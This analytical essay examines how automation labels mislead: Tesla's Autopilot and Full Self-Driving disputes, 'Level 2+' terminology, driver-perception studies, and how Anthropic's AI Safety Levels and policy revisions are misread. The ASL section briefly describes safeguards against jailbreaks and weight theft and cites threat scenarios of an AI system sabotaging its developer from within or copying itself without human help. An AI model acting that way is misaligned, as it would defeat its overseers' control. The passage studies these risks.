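On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had complied and would keep its licences. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* reports that Tesla had gone further in January and discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Tesla also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only as a monthly subscription. Electrek points out that a subscription does not depend on a promise of full autonomy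 later. Buyers who paid $8,000 had more reason to care what the software would become than subscribers, who pay for the current month and can cancel.

The DMV accepted "(Supervised)" as an adequate disclaimer within the name, although Cox had found disclaimers elsewhere inadequate. Buyers are more likely to see a warning in the name, but the name is now contradictory, because a car that needs constant supervision is not fully self-driving. European officials have been less accommodating. When Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version of the software in April 2026, they said that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany objected to the name, and Tesla replaced it in Europe that autumn.

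### Tesla's court challenge

In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the California DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that any consumers were confused. It also says nobody can buy or use its driver-assistance features without encountering repeated warnings, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

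Tesla had reason to sue over the California DMV's order even after complying with it, though Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* finds this contradictory. Tesla had only until 14 February to seek court review, so it had to file before the DMV announced its compliance decision. Compliance also removed only the threat of suspension. The finding of false advertising remained on record, and customers suing Tesla could cite it.

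The argument about confusion is the most substantial part of the lawsuit. Cox based her decision largely on what a reasonable person could believe, and a court could decide that the DMV needed direct evidence of what buyers actually believed. Tesla's own evidence may not help it, since Electrek reports that a poll by the company's expert found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused.

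### Selling a future tier as a present one

Tesla told website visitors that the cars it was selling had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Buyers could not check whether the cameras and computers were good enough without finished self-driving software. A company can repeat such a claim for years before anyone can test it. Electrek estimates that about 4 million Teslas on the road lack the hardware Tesla said they had.

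Tesla customers in California have sued over this hardware claim in federal court. They say it persuaded them to pay extra for software that does not work. Tesla denies this. In 2025, District Judge Rita Lin allowed them to sue as a group. She ruled that thousands of prospective buyers had probably seen the claim, which applied to cars sold from October 2016 onwards.

A three-judge Ninth Circuit appeals panel threw out her order on 16 October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the panel held that the customers could not show that every member of the group had been exposed to the statement. It did not decide whether the statement was false, and the lawsuit continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the customers have asked the full court to reconsider.

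Buyers who sue together for refunds have to connect the company's claim to everyone in the group. This is harder when the company spreads the claim across web pages, interviews and sales conversations that different customers encountered at different times. The DMV did not have to make that connection because it was trying to discipline a licence holder. Cox could assess the advertising by its likely effect on a reasonable person, without tracing what each customer had read.

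### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Other companies add plus signs to an official level. Mobileye, a driving technology supplier, uses "Level 2+", and Mercedes-Benz describes its MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO as "Level 2++". According to The Autopian's *PSA*, Mercedes-Benz shifted its focus to this system as it dropped its Level 3 system. Drivers must watch the road constantly when using the newer system, which the Level 3 system did not require. The plus signs make that difference sound smaller than it is.

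The Autopian, a car website, objects that Mercedes-Benz's "Level 2++" label confuses how sophisticated a system is with how much supervision it needs. It compares a skilful Level 2 system to a gifted six-year-old, who still needs a babysitter. It adds that if the plus signs modified what Level 2 stands for, "Level 2++" should mean that the driver must watch even more closely. The objection is sound, though the article wrongly describes Level 1 as entirely human driving, which is Level 0.

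The terms "L2+" and "L2++" may have begun as engineering shorthand. An anonymous commenter on the article wrote that companies first used "L2+" for hands-off systems that worked only on certain stretches of road, then "L2++" for systems that worked beyond them. The comment is weak evidence, but it suggests why the terms have lasted. J3016 assigns the same level to a system that keeps a car in its motorway lane and one that drives it across a city, and engineers and marketers both want to distinguish them.

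Koopman, who disputed Tesla's classification of its beta, used to share the objection to "Level 2+". In 2022 he called it a "totally made up marketing term" and predicted that companies would abuse the Level 2 and 2+ designations to evade regulation. But in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, Koopman (2024) argues for making Level 2+ an official category. He knows that J3016 forbids the notation, but companies use it anyway, and he thinks regulators urgently need a consistent definition.

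Koopman proposes classifying a Level 2 feature as Level 2+ if it can also change roads, such as by turning at an intersection or taking an exit ramp. A feature that only follows a single road stays at Level 2, even if it can change lanes. Tesla's Full Self-Driving and its older Navigate on Autopilot would both be Level 2+. Koopman wants legislators to regulate Level 2+ the same way as Level 3.

Koopman bases this on how people behave when they supervise a machine. Drivers pay less attention as the automation improves, because they have little to do when the car almost never makes a mistake. They also have to guess whether the car has noticed a hazard, and by the time they are sure it has not, it may be too late to intervene. Koopman doubts that camera monitoring can keep a bored driver alert for hours. He concludes that the car must stay safe until the driver re-engages, which could take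 10 or 30 seconds, or longer. That requirement is closer to what people expect of a Level 3 system than of a Level 2 one.

Outsiders could check Koopman's cut-off directly, because a passenger can see whether a car makes a turn. If California adopted it, a company could no longer keep an advanced prototype outside the permit rules just by choosing how to describe its plans.

A drawback of the proposal is that it would add a tier based partly on a car's abilities to a scale otherwise based on roles. Carmakers could then advertise an officially recognised "Level 2+" as a superior product, although Koopman created the category because he considers such products riskier. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by adopting his cut-off under a name without a plus sign.

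### China's advertising rules

China's regulators have restricted the wording of car advertisements across the industry. On 16 April 2025, after a fatal accident involving a Xiaomi electric car, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met nearly 60 carmakers' representatives. It told them to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025). Sixth Tone's *China Tells Carmakers* (2025) also lists "valet parking", "one-click summon" and "eyes-off" among the terms that officials targeted. Carscoops reports that carmakers must instead make a system's automation level clear. If officials insist on the recognised levels, carmakers will find it difficult to use a label like "Level 2++".

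A list of forbidden words is quick to enforce because an inspector can find "autonomous driving" in an advertisement without a survey or expert witness. California's DMV might have avoided part of its dispute with Tesla if it had kept the forbidden words from its 2016 draft. But carmakers can get around a list by inventing new terms. In August 2025, China's market regulator and industry ministry proposed a broader test in a draft notice, which would prohibit any name or promotion that could lead consumers to believe that driver assistance is autonomous driving or has functions it lacks. This is close to the standard Cox applied to "Autopilot".

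The draft also told companies not to exaggerate performance in ways that could encourage people to drive at unsafe speeds. The market regulator planned more inspections of advertising and joint investigations with the ministry, according to China Daily's *China proposes tighter rules on marketing of assisted driving features*. The regulator also planned to have recall agencies assess exaggerated claims, so officials would treat misleading marketing partly as a product safety problem.

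In September 2025 the ministry opened a consultation on a mandatory safety standard for "combined driving assistance", the Chinese regulators' term for Level 2 systems. Sagathevan (2025), in *China Moves to Tighten Rules on L2 Driving Assistance*, reports that the standard would provide a technical basis for market access, quality supervision and accident investigations. China has also issued a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*. A carmaker that wants to sell a car as Level 3 will have to meet safety requirements as well as word its marketing carefully, although neither standard is an advertising rule.

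## What drivers take the labels and names to mean

Most people can tell a car they have to drive from a car that needs no driver. They do much worse with the systems in between, which include every Level 2 feature. Their beliefs matter legally as well as for safety, because the California ruling against Tesla depended on what a reasonable person could take a name to mean.

Researchers have measured what people believe a feature can do or requires of them, what drivers say they do or would do at the wheel, and what drivers actually do. Most of the studies are surveys of beliefs, which are weaker evidence of danger than recordings of drivers' hands and feet, because a person can hold a false belief about a feature and still drive carefully.

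### How people understand the six levels

In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues from MIT and Consumer Reports tested whether drivers could work out their own job from a description of each level. They surveyed 292 car owners online in July 2018. They recruited the owners through university websites, and the average age was over 60, so the sample was not a cross-section of drivers. In the survey, 111 owners read the SAE terms and definitions, and the other 181 read six categories that the team wrote for consumers, with names such as "Assisted Driving", "Supervised Driving" and "Driverless".

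After each definition, respondents ticked which of four tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They scored a point for each task they correctly ticked or left blank. Random guessing would average 2 out of 4. The respondents averaged 2.77, which the researchers call a "low to moderate" understanding.

Only "No Driving Automation", "Assisted Driving" and "Driverless", towards the ends of the scale, scored above 3. "Supervised Driving", the consumer name for Level 2, scored 2.63, about the same as SAE's "Partial Driving Automation". The consumer categories use plainer language, but they did better than the SAE levels in only two cases out of six, worse in two and about the same in two.

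The lowest scores were for a car that drives itself only under certain conditions, such as on highways. The best of three consumer names for it, "Conditional Self-Driving", scored 1.62, which is worse than guessing. The question may partly explain the low scores, since a respondent who pictured the part of the trip after the highway had good reason to tick steering and braking. SAE's Level 4 definition scored significantly higher, perhaps because it explicitly states that the user is not expected to respond to a request to intervene.

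Seppelt and colleagues measured only beliefs, and their respondents could see a definition. A buyer who sees only "Level 2" on a website has less information.

Seppelt and colleagues proposed replacing the six levels with two words for consumers, "driving" and "riding", because people could separate only the extremes. The words indicate who is responsible for safety at that moment. Using a Level 2 feature would count as driving, however well the feature steers. The team did not test the two words in its surveys, so the proposal is an inference from the failure of the six categories. Level 3 fits neither word well, because the person is riding until an alert sounds and must be driving again seconds later.

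Two words may also leave out much of what drivers want to know. In *Levels of What?* (2021), Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo interviewed 20 drivers who had each spent about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. The researchers told the drivers that the car was a prototype with two automated modes, one like a Level 2 feature and the other like a Level 4 feature for traffic jams, but a person hidden in the back seat was driving with a second steering wheel and set of pedals.

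The participants described each mode by the traffic and roads where it worked, what the car could do, and what they had to do themselves. About half of their statements concerned their own role. They did not think in levels or simply divide the modes into "drive" and "don't drive". Novakazi and colleagues turned this into three questions a designer should answer for the driver: when can I use the system, what does the vehicle do, and what do I do? The words "driving" and "riding" answer only the third question.

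All 20 participants understood that the Level 2 mode needed their constant attention and that the Level 4 mode did not. They had heard this twice, in an interview room and again in the car, so their understanding may reflect those instructions. Even so, several were unsure who was in control at Level 2, and one called it "ambiguous" how much responsibility the system would take. Some also believed that the Level 4 mode could recognise traffic lights and signs, which it could not. The study identifies kinds of confusion, but its sample is too small to show how common they are.

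### What people infer from a name

Buyers usually see a product's name before they read any definition. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, tested what drivers infer from the name alone. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018. Interviewers asked each driver about two Level 2 systems, picked at random from five, and asked which activities would be safe while each system was running. They gave the system's name but not its carmaker or a description, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

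Teoh's *Driving Automation Research Program* (2019) gives the results for eleven activities, five of which are below.

| Percentage who thought it safe to | Autopilot | Traffic Jam Assist | Super Cruise | Driving Assistant Plus | ProPilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take hands off the wheel | 48 | 21 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| Keep feet away from the pedals | 37 | 25 | 37 | 25 | 30 |
| Text | 16 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
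| Watch a video | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Take a nap | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"Autopilot" ranked first or tied for first for every activity. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel without a warning, but only 27% thought this was safe. The names therefore led people to overestimate some systems and underestimate others.

The names were assigned to drivers at random, so differences between the groups can't easily explain the result. But the effect of the word "Autopilot" can't be separated from the effect of Tesla's reputation, because many respondents had presumably heard of Tesla's system and few would have known Driving Assistant Plus. The survey also measured beliefs among the general public, few of whom had driven a car with such a system.

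Other researchers have found a similar pattern with generic wording. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Harms and others in which drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name used "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist" or "assistant". The same study found that 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car was on the European market at the time.

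### Whether "(Supervised)" helps

Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", and California accepted the change. By then, the polling company Ipsos had tested both names for the UK's Department for Transport. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports the results of this online survey of 2,186 people aged 16 to 75, carried out in March 2025 and weighted to match the UK population. Respondents chose how much attention each feature needs, then said whether the person in the driver's seat can do various things while it is on.

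| Percentage who answered | Full Self-Driving | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| No attention needed | 12 | 4 |
| Some attention needed | 32 | 39 |
| Full attention needed (correct) | 33 | 36 |
| Don't know | 23 | 21 |
| Can take hands off the wheel | 32 | 22 |
| Can watch TV on a built-in screen | 18 | 13 |
| Can use a hand-held phone | 18 | 12 |
| Can sleep or drink alcohol | 8 | 5 |

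Moss and colleagues conclude that adding the word "supervised" does not necessarily make things clearer, since 44% of respondents were wrong about the attention needed with or without it. With the word, fewer people thought the car needed no attention, but most of the change was towards "some attention", which the survey defined as being ready to take over in some situations. That is roughly the human's job at Level 3. Some people seem to have taken "supervised" to mean that the car needs a human on standby, without realising that the human must watch the road all the time.

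"(Supervised)" did help on the more concrete questions. The share of respondents who thought they could take their hands off the wheel fell by ten points, and fewer thought they could use a phone. The survey measured beliefs about what is allowed and did not ask what people would do themselves. Every respondent also judged both names, which gave them a reason to look for a difference, so the word may have less effect on a buyer who sees only one name.

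For "Autopilot", 42% of people were wrong about how much attention the driver must pay, about as many as for "Full Self-Driving". Fewer were wrong about "SuperCruise" (30%) and Ford's "BlueCruise" (26%), but mostly because more people said they did not know. Only 27% gave the right answer for BlueCruise, fewer than for either Tesla name. Obscure names leave people uninformed, but that is probably safer than making them confident in a wrong answer.

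Names can also make a self-driving feature sound like driver assistance. An Automated Lane Keeping System drives the car by itself on motorways, but 42% of respondents thought it needed their full attention. For Drive Pilot, which the survey also classed as self-driving, 32% made that mistake and 35% did not know. Mercedes-Benz had given drivers some cause for confusion by using the same name for a Level 2 system. Teoh lists "Drive Pilot" in a 2017 Mercedes among the Level 2 systems that IIHS tested.

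### What regular users say they do

IIHS also surveyed regular users, because people who own these cars know more about them than a random telephone respondent does. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a phone and online survey of 200 users of Super Cruise, 202 of Tesla's Autopilot and 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, all of which are Level 2 systems.

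Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes these drivers more precisely as comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road. All three groups also said they were more likely to do things such as eating or texting with the system on than when driving unassisted.

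This ranking differs from the telephone survey's, where "Autopilot" misled the most people and "Super Cruise" was close to the rest. If the name were the main influence on regular users, Autopilot should have come first here too. Unlike the other two systems, Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods. Its television commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). Once people have driven the car, the system's design and advertising may influence them more than its name.

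The owners differed in other ways too. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Men were the majority of both groups but only about half of the ProPILOT group. Mueller and colleagues caution that results from one group may not apply to another. The answers are also self-reported. Drivers may hide bad habits from an interviewer, or may say they feel comfortable not watching the road but still watch it.

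### What drivers do in the car

Testing whether a system's presentation changes what drivers do requires giving people the same car and varying what they are told. Singer and Jenness (2020) did this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*. They put 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 feature in a Cadillac with Super Cruise, with the Cadillac badges covered. Half were told the feature was called "AutonoDrive" and half were told it was called "DriveAssist". Within each half, a third read a printed guide, a third watched a video and a third had a demonstration on the road. All the participants then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

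In the experiment, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said before the drive that they had to pay attention to the road and be ready to take over at all times. Yet in all eight collision scenarios, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was more likely to expect the car to avoid the crash by itself. People can thus know the rule for their car's level and still overestimate the car, which gives them less reason to follow the rule.

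The AutonoDrive group also said they would be more willing to eat, drive faster than usual or hold a phone conversation while using the feature.

On the road, cameras recorded the participants' hands and feet in four two-minute samples. The AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group, and their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54%. This was not misuse, because Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, but the presentation changed the participants' behaviour as well as their written answers.

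A test more relevant to safety came near the end of the outward leg, when the system handed back control without advance notice. Most drivers took the wheel within four seconds. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than five seconds, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group, but Singer and Jenness found no statistically significant effect of branding on whether drivers responded within four seconds. The analysis included only 76 drivers, and the researcher in the passenger seat told slow drivers to take the wheel, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

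The groups differed in more than the name. The AutonoDrive guide had a photograph of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of its video read the system's limitations quickly and in a flat voice. Both versions contained the same essential safety information and nothing false. The results therefore apply to a whole style of marketing, which is how buyers normally encounter a name, but they can't isolate the effect of the word "AutonoDrive". After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that their system's name made the technology sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group.

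Singer and Jenness also describe a 2018 German simulator study by Körber and others that found clearer effects on safety. Participants drove with a Level 3 system after reading material that either promoted or lowered their trust in it. The high-trust group looked away from the road for longer, responded more slowly when they urgently had to take over, and were more likely to crash. The experiment varied the introduction to the system but not its name.

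Real crashes are harder to interpret. In March 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry's trailer in Florida, killing the driver. Federal investigators found that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel. IIHS links such crashes to misuse of Autopilot, and its president pointed out that Tesla's manual clearly calls the steering function a "hands-on feature". The investigators' finding is evidence of what the driver did, but not of whether he did it because of the name, because the car had driven well until then, or for some other reason.

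### Whether experience corrects a bad name

A carmaker could argue that a misleading name does little lasting harm because owners use the feature every day, receive its warnings and see its mistakes. Within weeks, they should know what it can do, whatever its name.

The best evidence for this is a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness summarise. The researchers gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out the system's problems and one added problems that did not exist. Over three drives in six weeks, the groups' beliefs about the system became more accurate. The people who had not been told about the problems trusted the system less after each drive and ended up trusting it least. A company that oversells a feature may therefore lose its customers' confidence.

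A follow-up on real roads in 2015 was less encouraging. Fifteen people learned the limitations of adaptive cruise control, then drove with it ten times over two months. Their understanding settled after about five drives, or three and a half hours, but they tended to forget the limitations they had not run into. Experience seems to correct drivers' false beliefs about common failures while weakening what they correctly believed about rare ones. For example, drivers who have learned that the system can miss a stopped lorry at a bad angle might have forgotten this by the time they meet one.

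The AAA Foundation experiment fits this. After about 35 minutes of mostly uneventful driving, participants in both groups were more confident in the system, including in situations it could not handle. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. Afterwards, 62% thought so. The gap between the two groups narrowed from all eight collision scenarios to three, mainly because the DriveAssist group, despite the system's cautious name, became more confident and moved towards the AutonoDrive group's mistakes. The AutonoDrive group's answers to those questions did not change significantly.

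Drivers also have to notice a failure to learn from it. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes with a Level 2 system. Most struggled to understand what was happening when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range. Half had received a short briefing on the dashboard icons, which did not help with this but did help them see when the car had stopped steering. Many of them still could not explain why it had stopped.

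Surveys of people with experience show a similar pattern, though the evidence has limits. In the Ipsos survey, 52% of those who had driven a car with at least one driver-assistance feature were wrong about how much attention "Full Self-Driving" needs, compared with 38% of those who had not. The survey counted features as simple as lane departure warnings, so most of these people had probably never used Tesla's software. They were also more likely to be young and male, and both young people and men did worse overall. People with no experience can also easily avoid a wrong answer by saying "don't know".

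In a 2021 survey by the market research company J.D. Power, 37% of all respondents picked a correct description of a self-driving car, but only 32% of Tesla owners did, according to Streetsblog's *Most Drivers Can't Differentiate AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021). The gap is small, and the scoring was open to dispute. J.D. Power accepted two answers, one of which described a car that drives itself only in some situations. Streetsblog's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) objects that calling such a Level 4 feature "fully automated" is incorrect under J3016 itself. The question also tested what owners knew about self-driving cars in general, so someone could fail it and still understand their own car.

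None of these studies followed the same owners from the day they bought a car. The IIHS survey of regular users comes closest to showing the effect of experience, and its results don't fit well with the idea that owners simply learn. Many of the drivers said they had suddenly had to take over because the automation did something unexpected. About 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched itself off and would not restart. This happens when a driver keeps ignoring warnings, though some of them may have been describing an ordinary brief interruption. Around half of these users were still comfortable not watching the road, even though they used the systems routinely and had seen them fail.

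## How Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are misread

"ASL-3" describes the protections around a Claude model, which Anthropic may apply without any proof that the model is dangerous. The label is easy to misread as a grade for how dangerous the model is, partly because Anthropic has twice changed what the term means.

### From a threshold to a set of safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, sets four capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Two of the thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the other two concern AI that does AI research.

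| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 Security and Deployment |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 Security and Deployment (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
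| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 Security, and probably a written case |

The number in a capability threshold's name can differ from the ASL it requires. The AI R&D-4 threshold requires ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. A model that reached it could therefore have level 3 protection against theft and level 2 protection against misuse, so no single ASL would describe it.

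Full testing began when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had fully tested. This meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computation, or six months of accumulated improvements such as fine-tuning. Staff then had to identify how an attacker might misuse the model, test it for the relevant abilities with its safety training removed, and forecast how much the results would rise with further work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the decision.

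To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below every threshold. Otherwise, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, apply the ASL-3 safeguards and check whether the model needed ASL-4. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. A model may therefore have ASL-3 safeguards because it has a dangerous ability, or only because Anthropic could not show that it lacks one.

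### What "ASL" has referred to

From September 2023, Anthropic used "ASL" to describe both models and safeguards. It dropped that usage on 15 October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model.

The term narrowed again in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) included an appendix of "Notes on ASLs". According to the appendix in version 3.4, Anthropic still uses ASLs to distinguish the protections it maintains for existing models. For future abilities, it no longer lists the controls a developer must have, an approach it found "overly rigid", and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make. At the lower weapons threshold, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that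 using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

"An ASL-3 model" is now at best shorthand for a model that Anthropic protects to the ASL-3 standard. People misread the label when they use it to infer what a model can do, for example by assuming that two models under ASL-3 must be about equally capable. That inference was never safe, and it is less safe under the 2026 policy. In 2025 Anthropic expected its upper weapons threshold to require ASL-4. The nearest equivalent in version 3.4 is AI that can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, and Anthropic plans to apply protections to it that are "at least as strong as" ASL-3 and cover more kinds of use. Models on either side of that threshold could therefore both be under ASL-3.

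Anthropic, which coined the term, has itself mixed its meanings. It referred to "ASL-N models" in the changelog on 31 March 2025, more than five months after restricting the term to safeguards. It made the opposite mistake in its February 2026 post introducing version 3.0, describing the 2023 levels as sets of safeguards without mentioning that they had also been categories of model. Williams and Freund describe the original levels the same way in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Since both Anthropic and two specialists have read a later meaning back into the first policy, it is hard to blame journalists or customers for still using the first meaning.

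### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, as it had for earlier models, so it followed its rule and treated the model as though it had, without having determined that it did. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed under ASL-2. The different labels reflected what Anthropic could show about each model, which is not quite the same as what each could do.

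Under the Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to make the model robust against persistent attempts at misuse. It relied mainly on classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 combined these classifiers with three other protections: controls on who gets access, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

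The Security Standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Anthropic aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. It expected this work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. So a reader who takes "ASL-3 security" to mean that nobody can steal the model is also misreading the label.

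Nine months later, the question about weapons was still open, in what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". The company wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing such tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic had also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

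The precaution worked as a safety rule because the safeguards were in place long before anyone could settle the question. It worked less well as a signal to others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty, though a good reason for precaution, made a weak case to outsiders.

### The change eight days earlier

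On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version, 2.2, excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state has compromised them. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covers the risk from employees in general, but not from those best placed to steal the weights.

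Critics can say that Anthropic adjusted the tier just as it came due. Meeting a requirement proves little if the company can relax it a week before the deadline. Even if the new wording was right, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic changed it to fix a mistake or to make the requirement easier to meet.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision and explained it in the changelog. The danger at CBRN-3 comes from many people getting access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on every kind of request than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so theft by employees would add little to this risk. At AI R&D-4, the main worry is an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which generally does not depend on theft.

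The first reason is only partly convincing, because a single employee who put the weights on the internet would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Having few possible thieves makes such a leak less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would do. The second reason makes sense for insiders, but it makes it unclear why AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 Security Standard at all. Neither reason explains the timing, and Anthropic's explanation leaves open whether it could have met the standard as previously worded.

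Anthropic had moved a cut-off before, in October 2024. Its 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The 2024 change made this ability a checkpoint instead, which prompts further testing and faster preparation but does not automatically raise the safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the trigger while still working out what the threats were, and now believed that such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

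Changes like these are reasonable in a young field, where a fixed policy would soon be useless. But carmakers classify their features using definitions from SAE International, while Anthropic writes its own definitions, tests its models against them, and decides when to revise them.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Anthropic had begun to doubt its numbered levels before it first applied ASL-3. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. On 31 March 2025 it dropped this promise because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The table of thresholds above shows the difficulty. Skill at weapons science and AI research can advance at different speeds, and each calls for its own safeguards. A single scale works only if dangerous abilities advance together. Anthropic decided to reconsider all its thresholds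 whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic gave three reasons: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. In 2023 it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later. To show how hard their requirements might be to meet, it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

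According to Williams and Freund, part of Anthropic's case for changing the scheme was that the old policy rewarded the company for not declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because a declaration would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. California's permits gave Tesla the same incentive to understate.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to resist state-level thieves, which the old policy reserved for ASL-4, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also removed its pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It promised instead to publish a list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models.

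Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, first reacted negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its pledge. They became more positive on closer study. A footnote to the old pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They note that the ASL-3 protections already in place remain.

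Williams and Freund report that some less forgiving critics complained that Anthropic had let the pledge look more binding than it was. Others argue that the pledge was stronger than Anthropic's defenders now suggest. On either account, readers could not tell from the policy how firm the commitment was, and both groups have reason to trust the next one less. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework".

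Their favourable verdict is persuasive about honesty, but less persuasive about whether outsiders can check a company's safeguards. An auditor can compare a list of required controls with what a company has installed, but a "strong argument" has no fixed pass mark. Anthropic concedes that parties may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Fixed levels gave outsiders definite requirements to hold the company to, even if those requirements were sometimes wrong.

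### Rewording the automated-research threshold

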